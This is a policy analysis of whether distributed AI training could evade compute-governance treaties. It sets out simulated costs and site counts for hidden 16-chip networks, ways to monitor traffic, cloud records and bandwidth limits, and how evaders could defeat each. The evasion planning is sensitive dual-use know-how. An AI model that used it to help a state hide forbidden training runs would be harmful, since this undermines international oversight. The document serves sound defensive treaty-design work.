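Epoch AI seems to have overestimated the effective speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B, and correcting the figure strengthens the conclusion it supports. Epoch AI put the speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The run's settings imply about 7 × 10^16, which makes the gap closer to 4,000-fold. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's range better, since folding@home's peak is about 34 times higher.

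Epoch AI still sees a problem for regulators, because decentralised developers may train models large enough to matter even if they stay well behind the frontier, and rules that depend on finding large data centres would not reach them.

### Why a state is in a different position

Epoch AI's doubt is about recruiting participants, which a state that already owns AI chips doesn't need to do. Such a state can order its agencies or companies to use the chips and keep them running throughout the run. On Epoch AI's figures, the compute needed is modest for a government. If each H100 delivers 10^15 useful FLOP per second, as in the earlier table, about 2,400 of them would match folding@home at its peak and cost about $73 million at $30,000 each. About 11,600 would reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, before any losses from splitting the run.

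A single owner also avoids some of the waste in volunteer networks. Covenant AI had to guard against participants who copied others' work or sent bad updates, and it kept spare sites ready to replace any that left. On average, 24.4 sites submitted updates each round and the system used 16.9 of the submissions, discarding about 30 per cent. When too few sites took part, Covenant AI had to extend its training schedule. A government would trust its own sites and know in advance how many it had. It could install the same chips everywhere, put thousands at each site, and pay for better connections than volunteers have at home.

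Cost is the other reason the forecast doesn't carry over. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres, but Scher and Thiergart pointed out that a government set on breaking an agreement could accept the extra cost.

A state that split a very large model among many sites would still lose an unknown amount of compute, and it would first have to get the chips. Epoch AI's forecast covers how many chips strangers will lend, so it can't be used to estimate how many a government can buy or smuggle.

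## Whether a frontier-scale run could stay below site thresholds

The strictest proposed agreement would register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so a state that wanted its unregistered sites to look lawful would have to split its chips into groups no larger than that. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how many such sites a large run would need, what the hardware would cost and how good the model would be.

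### The scenario

Rahman imagines a well-funded developer trying to avoid detection by a regulator who monitors satellite images, heat, power, water and internet traffic and inspects suspicious buildings. Each site holds at most 16 H100-equivalents and communicates with the others at 100 Mbit/s, thousands of times slower than links inside a data centre. The simulator covers only pretraining, because later stages are easier to distribute across sites.

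The run can last up to 740 days. This limit comes from an earlier Epoch AI argument that when chips and methods improve quickly, a shorter run that starts later will overtake a very long one. The longest sensible run, in years, is

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At today's rates (1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year) the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement would slow growth to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, which gives 1/(0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030), or about two years.

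### How the simulator values a split run

Rahman first reduces the number of operations the chips perform to local-equivalent compute, the measure used earlier for DiLoCo:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

The efficiency η is the product of up to four fractions:

- The interval between exchanges costs 2 to 10 per cent in most of the runs Rahman modelled. The fraction is 1 − α log₁₀(H), where α is about 0.05 for a model of 250 billion weights. At H = 50 it is about 0.91.
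- Compressing each update 150-fold costs 1 per cent.
- Averaging many replicas usually costs the most. This fraction ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 as sites are added, and it is better for larger models.
- Compressing activations costs something only if the operator splits the model itself between sites.

A second reduction allows for a model that is too small. Work on a DeepMind model called Chinchilla showed that each amount of training compute has a best combination of model size and quantity of text. Rahman's figures imply about 26 tokens per weight. A site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, and 16 H100s can train at most about 91 billion weights. An operator with more compute than suits a model of that size can only train it on more text, which helps less and less. This is overtraining, and Rahman charges for it with another fraction, χ:

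quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

### What the simulator finds

The table gives the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for each target. The column for operations performed comes from dividing local-equivalent compute by η.

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Local-equivalent compute | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
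| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 | 112 | $6.3 million | 5.7 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 101 | 1,616 | $91 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 31,250 older chips | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
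| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman estimates that an evader could break the strict agreement for under $2 million, the EU AI Act for $31 million and California's SB 53 for $3.8 billion. These prices are for local-equivalent compute, and the quality-adjusted figures are much less favourable to the evader. The 34-site run produces a model that a single cluster could match with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the quality-adjusted compute by only 3.3.

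Rahman argues that this column is too harsh when overtraining is modest, because developers often overtrain on purpose to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. That argument is reasonable for the 10^24 run, which uses 1.3 times the ideal amount of text. It is weaker for the 34-site run, which uses 7 times the ideal amount, and does not hold for the largest run, which uses 51 times.

In the 34-site case, each site has 16 Nvidia GH200 chips with a combined top speed of 3.17 × 10^16 operations per second in 8-bit format. Running at that speed for 740 days, the 34 sites would perform 6.9 × 10^25 operations. To get 10^25 local-equivalent FLOP at an efficiency of 0.37, they must perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which is 39 per cent of the maximum. That is a believable rate for a well-run cluster, and the other rows up to Llama 3.1-405B imply about the same rate.

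The same calculation for the 4,706-site network gives a rate of under 3 per cent. This is probably because each pair of sites shares one model of 180 billion weights and must pass activations over a 100 Mbit/s connection at every step, so the chips spend most of their time waiting. The $3.8 billion therefore buys hardware that is mostly idle, and the figure depends heavily on the assumed connection speed.

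A drafter also has to decide whether a legal threshold counts all operations performed or discounts them for inefficiency. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues counts them all. By that measure, the 34-site network would pass 10^25 FLOP after about nine months, long before it reached that total with the discount. Counting all operations is easier to apply, since inspectors would not have to agree on an efficiency model first.

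### The price of staying under 16 chips

Rahman estimates that splitting the 10^25 FLOP run across sites costs about three times as much as running it at one site. With the same running speed and time limit, a single cluster would need about 200 H100s, costing roughly $10 million. For 10^26 FLOP, a single cluster would need about 2,000 H100s, costing roughly $100 million, compared with $3.8 billion for the network of tiny sites.

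A site of 2,000 H100s would draw 3 to 4 MW with cooling, and public satellite analysis does not reliably find sites that small. A state willing to hide an unregistered cluster could therefore use sites of that size instead of thousands of 16-chip sites. The advantage of the 16-chip sites is deniability, because inspectors who found one would see only as many chips as anyone may own.

The registration threshold is therefore worth having even if it can be evaded, because it makes an evader choose between a site that is plainly illegal if found and a network that costs up to 38 times as much. But the site is a serious risk to the evader only if inspectors have some chance of finding a building that uses as much power as a large hospital.

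### How well the evidence supports the figures

Rahman fitted the loss factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated them to models up to 300 times larger and replica counts up to 250 times higher. The two-site and seven-site cases are within the tested number of replicas, and Covenant-72B has since used about 17 sites to train a model nearly as large as the one in the 10^24 row. The 34-site case has about twice as many replicas as the largest experiment and a model ten times larger than any in the fit. No published run of any quality comes close to the 4,706-site case.

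The replica penalty can be compared with Horoi and colleagues' results on a model of 512 million weights. Converted from loss to compute as before, their plain DiLoCo runs kept about 72 per cent of the compute with 8 replicas, 35 per cent with 32 and 17 per cent with 64. Rahman's total efficiency is 60 per cent with 7 sites, 37 per cent with 34 and 26 per cent with 101. With few sites, Rahman therefore estimates a lower efficiency for a model of 160 billion weights than Horoi and colleagues measured on a model 300 times smaller. Since larger models have generally lost less compute, the 34-site figure could well be too low. Beyond about 50 sites, Rahman's penalty grows more slowly than the measured one, and the estimate depends on large models continuing to lose less.

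The 1 per cent deduction for compression has weaker support. Rahman takes it from Covenant-72B and treats that model's scores as confirming the simulator at this scale, but the scores cannot isolate the effect of compression because the training text also differed. The small tests by Sarfi and colleagues with similar compression and a similar interval between exchanges do not isolate it either, because their extra loss of 2.6 per cent includes the ordinary effect of using 16 replicas.

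Covenant-72B's chips ran at less than a quarter of their top 16-bit speed. If the chips at the 34 sites ran no faster relative to their top speed, the sites would reach about 3 × 10^24 local-equivalent FLOP in two years, under a third of the target. A government should do better than Covenant-72B's volunteers did, but how much better is a guess.

Rahman acknowledges that the estimates for the largest cases, where sites share a model, are especially sensitive to assumptions. Pessimistic values for compressing activations would cut quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites by about half. The overtraining penalty could be larger or smaller than estimated, because the Chinchilla experiments stopped at 280 billion weights and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman considers the finding that distributed runs can cross the thresholds robust, but not the precise figures above 10^26 FLOP. That seems right for the 10^24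 and 10^25 thresholds. At 10^26, it is doubtful that even the finding that runs can cross the threshold is robust, because so little has been tested and the resulting model would be poor for its cost.

### Text and time

Rahman also favours the evader by assuming an unlimited supply of good training text. He concedes that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, more than open-web developers have assembled, but this understates the problem. By the standard formula of six operations per weight per token, the 34-site run would need 28 trillion tokens and the 4,706-site run about 235 trillion. An operator without that much text would have to repeat it, and repeated text teaches a model less.

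The two-year duration matters more, since the risk of discovery gives an evader a reason to finish sooner. Rahman says that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds "by wide margins", but the arrangements in the table would not. Each is the cheapest that reaches its target in 740 days, so in six months it would do about a quarter of the work. The 34-site network would reach 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well short of 10^25, and the two-site network would miss 10^24. Even the 625-site network would only just approach 10^25, at fourteen times the cost of the 34-site one. An operator who wanted to finish in six months would choose a different arrangement, which might be cheaper than the 625-site network, but the long run is clearly one of the main reasons small networks look affordable.

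The cost estimates for the two enacted laws are also hard to take literally. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 limits the size of an unregistered cluster, so a developer who wanted to escape them would have no reason to split a run into 16-chip sites. Rahman also justifies the two-year run by assuming that an agreement has slowed the whole field. At today's growth rates, and with the run limited to four and a half months, the 34 sites would reach less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The $31 million and $3.8 billion are better understood as the costs of passing 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, respectively, under an agreement as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

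### A limit on memory

Existing and proposed registration rules measure clusters only by computing speed. An evader can therefore use chips with a lot of memory for their speed to fit a larger model into a site below the threshold. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips, for example, count as just under 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s.

Rahman proposes registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, and MIRI has adopted this change in its draft agreement. Under the memory limit, an unregistered site could have at most sixteen of those A100s, worth about 5 H100-equivalents, or eight GH200s, worth about 8. The change therefore in effect lowers the computing threshold for chips with a lot of memory for their speed.

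In the simulator, the limit cuts the largest model an unregistered site can train from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. Rahman estimates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50 per cent more. In a summary a month earlier, MIRI gave the same increase in sites but wrote that the change "nearly doubles" the cost. MIRI was describing frontier-scale models in general, which may explain the difference. For the 34-site case, the published figures imply about 170 sites and $46 million.

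An extra $15 million would not deter a government, but the extra sites might, because each needs premises, equipment and someone to maintain it. If each site had an independent 1 per cent chance of being exposed during the run, the chance of at least one exposure would rise from 29 per cent with 34 sites to 82 per cent with 170.

The limit does not affect two of the three headline cases. Rahman's cheapest arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP use sites of 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 GB of memory and so do not exceed the limit. It would therefore still be possible to evade the strict agreement's training ban for $1.6 million. To prevent this, drafters would have to lower the registration threshold for H100s as well, or find the sites by other means.

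The burden on lawful owners looks small. A standard server of eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, half the limit, and most research workstations have less. Newer chips will change that, since a single server of eight B200s already exceeds both limits.

### How much compute a frontier model needs

Rahman concludes that distributed runs could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". On the quality-adjusted measure, the most expensive network in the table provides 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took the same amount, and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times as much. If capability depended only on compute, the network's models would be years behind the frontier.

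Whether a frontier-scale run could stay below site thresholds also depends on its methods, and Anthropic has recently given some idea of how much. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's pretraining losses over time, published in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP. That would put those models below the threshold in SB 53.

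In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed since could reduce the compute for a model of that level to about 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but the point about "most" is sound. Training a frontier model in 2026 probably takes from somewhat below 10^26 FLOP to a few times 10^26.

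Pretraining compute is also a weaker predictor of a model's ability than it used to be. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining result. Kaplan attributes the differences to reinforcement learning. The comparisons are rough because the evaluation settings differed, but they matter for a hidden network because quality-adjusted compute describes only the pretrained model. An operator could still improve a mediocre pretrained model a good deal through reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread among sites.

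### A target that keeps falling

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a survey of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training dangerous models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Distributed training threatens the first condition, and better algorithms threaten both because they reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Barnett rates distributed training as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

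Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls vary widely. An often-cited study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that pretraining compute fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and found a fall of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) included later training stages and looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute. It found a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are combined, and forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

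A reader commenting on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produce most of the high estimate. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute, so later models could match them with less. The objection is a good reason to expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall more slowly from now on. It is less reassuring for treaty drafters, because it also means that the first models to reach those abilities used more compute than they needed even at the time.

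The next table shows how much compute would be needed later to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The first row uses the slow rate that Rahman assumes under a strict agreement. The last column gives the case in Rahman's results with the closest quality-adjusted compute, for a two-year run that starts at that point.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Hidden network needed after two years |
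|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | Larger than any Rahman modelled |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 625 sites, $441 million |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 7 sites, $6 million |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | One site of 16 H100s, for under 8 months |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters far more here than any of the simulator's loss factors. Halving the efficiency of a split run sets the evader back by less than a year, even at the slowest of the three measured rates. The site counts are still too low for the faster rates, because an operator in a quickly improving field would gain by waiting or by running for a shorter time with more chips. The hidden team would also need the better methods. Leading developers keep many of these private, although an agreement like Plan A would make algorithmic advances public.

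A model that would have been at the frontier when the run began would also no longer be there two years later, unless the agreement had stopped everyone else from advancing. Such a model may not worry parties that want to prevent a rival from getting ahead. But if they set the limit because that level of ability was dangerous in itself, the model would be just as dangerous even if the level had become cheaper to reach.

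Barnett suggests that drafters could respond by reducing the largest cluster a person may keep unmonitored, though this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. There is little room to do this. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the registration threshold would have to drop from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than 3 after one year, and to less than half of one after two, to keep evasion equally hard. By then the register would have to list individual chips.

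## Monitoring and limiting the connections between sites

Sites that train one model together have to exchange data, however small they are. If verifiers could recognise or slow that exchange, it would matter less that the buildings look ordinary. They could observe internet traffic, collect records from cloud companies, or limit how fast chips communicate outside their own group.

### Who can see the links

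An operator who owns several sites can connect them by private cable. Kryś and colleagues note that the United States has a lot of unused optical fibre that large companies could use for this. Decentralised runs, whose sites belong to many contributors, normally use the public internet.

Most networks also have a hub, which is a server that combines updates or an organisation that directs the work. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo has a central synchroniser, and Covenant-72B's updates all passed through one storage service. A verifier who found the hub could trace the other sites from its connections, and closing the hub could stop the run. Kryś and colleagues warn that machines coordinating directly would leave no such point of control, although no training network had fully achieved this by mid-2025. They also expect these methods to spread advanced abilities to more developers and make it easier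 to split a run among cloud companies.

### Watching internet traffic

An observer can see how much data sites send each other, when, and between which addresses, even though encryption usually hides the updates themselves. A training run split across sites could leave traces in all three, since its sites exchange similar amounts of data at fairly regular intervals, with the same few addresses, for months.

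Kryś and colleagues think that traffic volumes and addresses might reveal such a run, but that this would be difficult unless cloud providers share what they see, and that an operator could probably obscure the pattern. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very weak against both private groups and states. In Rahman's simulations, a network of 16-chip sites passes 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic per site. The average American household connection downloads at 310 Mbit/s and uploads at 57 Mbit/s.

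That comparison slightly favors the evader, because households rarely use their full speed. A site that used 40 Mbit/s continuously would move about 430 GB a day, far more than most homes, though a company that backs up its data remotely might move as much.

The number of ordinary connections is a bigger problem. Suppose a state has 10 million connections, 34 of them at hidden sites, and a test flags every hidden site but also one ordinary connection in 1,000. Inspectors would have about 10,000 false alarms, or about 300 for each hidden site. In a state with 500,000 connections, they would have about 500 false alarms, which they could perhaps work through. But nobody has published a test with a known error rate, and Rahman says more research is needed to determine whether any such test is feasible.

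Treaty partners would also need the state's help to collect the data. Traffic between two sites in the same country may never cross a foreign network, so the partners would depend on local telecoms companies, which the government may own.

Connections between larger sites are easier to monitor. A model with hundreds of billions of weights, split among sites with thousands of chips each, may need links of many gigabits per second. An operator would probably have to lease that capacity, and inspectors could ask the fibre's owners who their customers are. Checking contracts is much easier than looking for a pattern in encrypted traffic.

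### Records from cloud providers

A developer who rents chips leaves a trail of customer records. Compute structuring means dividing a training run into pieces so that each falls below a reporting threshold. The name comes from finance, where money launderers split a large payment into small ones for the same reason.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that one provider could fairly easily notice a run spread over its own data centres, but that several providers would find it much harder if each saw only part of the run. It estimates that an evader would need more than ten providers to stay under the threshold, and argues that this number will rise as training runs grow. That is true for a developer who wants to keep up with the frontier, but an evader who wants a fixed level of ability needs less compute each year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes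 ten times the threshold today would take only slightly more than the threshold in two years, and the evader would need only two providers.

Pooling the records would close much of the gap. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe how a regulator could do it. Cloud companies already know who their customers are, which chips each has reserved and for how long, how much data enters and leaves, and how much energy the machines use. They don't need to see the customer's code or data. The method has four steps:

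1. Each provider compares a job's total compute, its computing speed and the bandwidth between its machines with set limits. A job over all three limits counts as training, and a job over one or two counts as possible training.
2. The provider reports these jobs to a regulator under a customer identifier.
3. The regulator adds up the customer's jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
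4. If the combined compute or speed is over the legal limit, the regulator inspects the customer.

Suppose the legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a customer runs 20 jobs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, four with each of five providers. Each provider sees less than a quarter of the threshold, but the regulator sees a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. To detect runs split up this way, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the compute limit in the first step at a hundredth of the legal threshold, because they would rather carry out some unnecessary inspections than miss a training run.

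The weak point in Seferis and Fist's method is the limit it sets on data exchange. They argue that rare synchronisation would not hide a parallel run, because even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave a conspicuous amount, and they suggest a limit "few orders of magnitude" below what ordinary training exchanges. Ordinary training of the 671-billion-weight model used in earlier examples would exchange about 630,000 TB per site, so a limit a thousand times lower would be 630 TB. With H at 100 and the compression used for Covenant-72B, each site would send about 43 TB. Nobody has shown that a model of that size would learn well under those conditions, but a drafter should still set the limit far lower than their rule implies. They also mention a safer rule, which is to treat as suspicious any job that looks like training and regularly exchanges data with the outside. They concede that their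 method would fail if sites could train almost independently.

The method also assumes that the regulator can tell when several customers are really one, which depends on how carefully providers check identities. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS reported that American cloud providers were not required to verify their customers or share information about them with the government.

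Even complete records cover only rented chips. A government using its own chips would not appear in them, and a government using a state-owned cloud company would be reporting on itself.

### Limiting the bandwidth that leaves a group of chips

Verifiers could also restrict the links directly. Copies of a model in training have to combine their results, while copies answering users' questions, which is called inference, do not need to communicate with each other. An inspector could therefore let chips exchange data quickly within a small group, called a pod, and only slowly outside it. Scher and Thiergart give 1 Mbit/s as an example of a slow link. Operators can add the necessary network equipment to existing data centres, and inspectors can check it with cameras without learning what the chips are computing.

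Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a group of chips training a 671-billion-weight model with ordinary methods would send and receive about 270 GB per second. They estimate that a rack of 72 chips answering questions with the same model would need about 1.4 MB per second, nearly 200,000 times less.

They then built a small prototype, in a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. It had two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, connected by a 100 Gbit/s link. The procedure went as follows:

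1. The Verifier proposes a limit on traffic between servers, between 1 and 10 Mbit/s by default. The Prover can ask for a higher one if its legitimate work needs it.
2. The Prover installs the Verifier's monitoring program on every server and vouches that it covers all the links and that nobody has altered its reports.
3. The program records traffic every 15 seconds and sends the figures to a database, which raises an alarm if they exceed the limit.
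4. The Verifier checks the reports.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 8 Mbit/s, about 3,000 times lower than the 25 Gbit/s in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The table shows the traffic they measured between the servers, excluding the short burst when a server first loads a model.

| Workload | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 16–24 Gbit/s on average |
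| DiLoCo training of an 8-billion-weight model, H = 500 | Bursts of 1.2–1.6 Gbit/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 5.6 Mbit/s |
| Generating short videos | Below 8 Mbit/s, with long gaps |
| Generating text | About 0.08 Mbit/s |

DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts still set off the alarm. The test was modest because it used a basic version of DiLoCo, without the compression that later methods add, and nothing slowed the bursts, which made them easy to spot. A hard bandwidth limit would be more useful than an alarm because it delays the exchange whether or not anyone notices it. At 8 Mbit/s, moving 100 GB takes 28 hours.

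The limit would need adjusting for real data centres. The researchers' estimate for a 72-chip rack, 1.4 MB per second (about 11 Mbit/s), would already exceed it. The image test handled only one request every two seconds, so a busier server might exceed it too.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge larger problems. The Prover could easily falsify the reports, because its own machines run the monitoring software. Data might also leave by channels that nobody monitors. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, so the limits may not stop a developer from improving an existing model. The limits also can't show which model a chip is running. Better distributed methods might allow training to run within the limit, and a limit on outside links doesn't affect training within a pod.

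### How loose a limit can be

Lucid Computing, a company that builds verification products, proposes a much looser limit in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. The proposal would allow each 72-chip rack 1 Gbit/s in each direction, at least twice what the company calculates the heaviest honest use would need. It would also send users' requests to racks at random, so that one rack could not reliably pass data to another.

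Lucid Computing estimates that this would make it at least 350 times as expensive to train a model ten times larger than today's frontier models. The figure comes from an analysis by an AI model, and nobody has yet built or attacked the system. Much of the protection comes from the memory needed to train a model that large, since a single copy would require at least 36 racks. Lucid Computing acknowledges that the guarantee is weaker for smaller models.

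The two limits would have very different effects on training a model that does fit in one rack. Suppose twenty racks trained the 671-billion-weight model, exchanging updates compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's every 500 steps. At ten seconds a step, each rack would train for 83 minutes and then download about 350 GB. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit, the download would take four days, making the run about 70 times slower. Under Lucid Computing's limit, ignoring the random routing, it would take 47 minutes and do little to slow the run. The quality of the resulting model is unknown.

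The size of the pod matters as much as the speed of its links. By Lucid Computing's figures, one rack performs about 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP per second in training, so it would reach 10^24 FLOP, the proposed threshold for a ban, in 40 days without exchanging any data with other racks. Bandwidth limits could therefore support an agreement that allows fairly large runs, but under the strictest proposal the pods would have to be far smaller than a rack.

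### Chips that work only in a fixed set

The limits described so far depend on equipment around the chips, but the chips themselves could also limit connections. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace this idea to a 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues, who proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips that cannot easily be connected to others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which each chip checks another chip's identity before exchanging data and accepts only chips in its own pod. Tampering would disable the chip. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, so operators would need an approved way to add replacements.

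This restriction would stay with a chip smuggled to a hidden site, unlike a limit on a data centre's network. But Rahman points out that current chips don't have the mechanism and that manufacturers can add it only to chips that already have certain firmware (built-in control software). The chips sold so far would remain usable for years.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that a fixed set would have modest near-term benefits, which may shrink quickly as distributed training improves. Like any other limit that leaves a slow outside connection in place, a fixed set is weak because an evader would use training methods that tolerate slow connections.

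### Declared chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, five of which include restrictions on bandwidth or delay. They class these restrictions as ways to stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, and treat the search for hidden facilities as a separate problem. If that search fails, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

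Bandwidth limits are still useful to an honest state. Suppose it has one declared data centre with 5,000 chips that runs chatbots. Without limits, its treaty partners might suspect that the site is one of several training a model together. With secure limits on small enough pods, the state could show that the site contributes little to any such run, without revealing its users' data. The partners would then only need to worry about chips outside the declared site, though the limits would give them no evidence about whether such chips exist.

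### Capping everyone's connection

A limit on public internet connections would affect hidden sites as well as declared ones, but it would also slow down other users. Rahman estimated the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP with 16-chip sites at different connection speeds.

| Connection at each site | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million | 5.7 × 10^24 |
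| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $19 million | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion | 9.5 × 10^24 |

Cutting the connection speed from 100 to 30 Mbit/s only quadruples an evader's cost, which a government could afford. Cutting it to 10 Mbit/s multiplies the cost by 90. The resulting model is better because pairs of sites share a larger one, but few evaders would pay that much for it. At 10 Mbit/s, however, a household would need 22 hours to download a 100 GB file that takes 43 minutes at the average American speed.

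Rahman calls the burden of such a cap extreme and recommends against it. It would also be hard to enforce, because there are too many customers to audit and a site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily pay for a better connection. Rahman rates caps as highly effective against private groups but not against states, which could exempt their own sites.

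## Counting a state's chips instead of its sites

Limits on connections affect only the chips that verifiers already know about. A hidden run needs chips no matter where its sites are, how many it uses, or how rarely they communicate, so verifiers could instead try to account for every AI chip a state has or controls, an approach known as aggregate verification. If a state has 2,000 chips and inspectors know where each one is and what it is doing, none are left for a secret run. Scher and Thiergart, who preferred this approach to searching for data centres, point out that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

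### The accounting identity

For each model of chip, a state's records should satisfy a simple identity:

expected stock = opening stock + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips retired

Verifiers then subtract the chips they can locate:

unaccounted stock = expected stock − chips located

Suppose a state that makes no chips starts the year with 1,200, imports 1,000, exports 150 and scraps 50. It should end the year with 2,000. If inspectors find 1,960, then 40 chips are unaccounted for, enough to fill five ordinary servers.

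| Term | Where the figure comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | The state's declaration, checked by inspection | Chips that the state never declared |
| Made | Chip makers' production and sales records | A state may control its own makers |
| Imported and exported | Customs records of both countries, sellers' invoices | Smuggling, and chips shipped inside other equipment |
| Retired | Owners' reports, inspection of the scrap | A chip reported as dead may still work |
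| Located | Inspections, cameras, remote location checks | Chips that someone moves between inspections |

Scher and Thiergart suggest counting all the chips once, by declaration and inspection, and then watching them with security cameras so that none leave unnoticed. After that, verifiers only have to track changes.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's reporting that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's own check of the company's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. That left about 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for. Nobody has shown where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

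Chips were missing from Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. If they entered Malaysia and are now in another country, the gap is in Malaysia's records, while the other country's records may look perfect. Verifiers therefore can't confirm that a state has no undeclared site by checking only that state's records. They also need to know that chips haven't disappeared from anywhere else, so the accuracy of records worldwide matters even when the state being checked has hardly any chips.

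### How accurate the count must be

Verifiers can tolerate unaccounted chips as long as there are too few to complete a forbidden run before anyone finds them. In Rahman's simulations, 544 chips at 34 hidden sites reach 10^25 FLOP in two years, and 32 chips at two sites reach 10^24. The table compares those numbers with chip stocks of different sizes.

| Chips in the state (H100-equivalents) | Chips missed with a 1% error | Largest tolerable error, 10^25 FLOP | Largest tolerable error, 10^24 FLOP |
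|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | Whole stock is too small | 16% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 27% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.003% |

If a state has 2,000 chips, a 1 per cent error leaves 20 unlocated, which is too few for either run, but if it has a million, the same error leaves 10,000. In one hidden cluster, those 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

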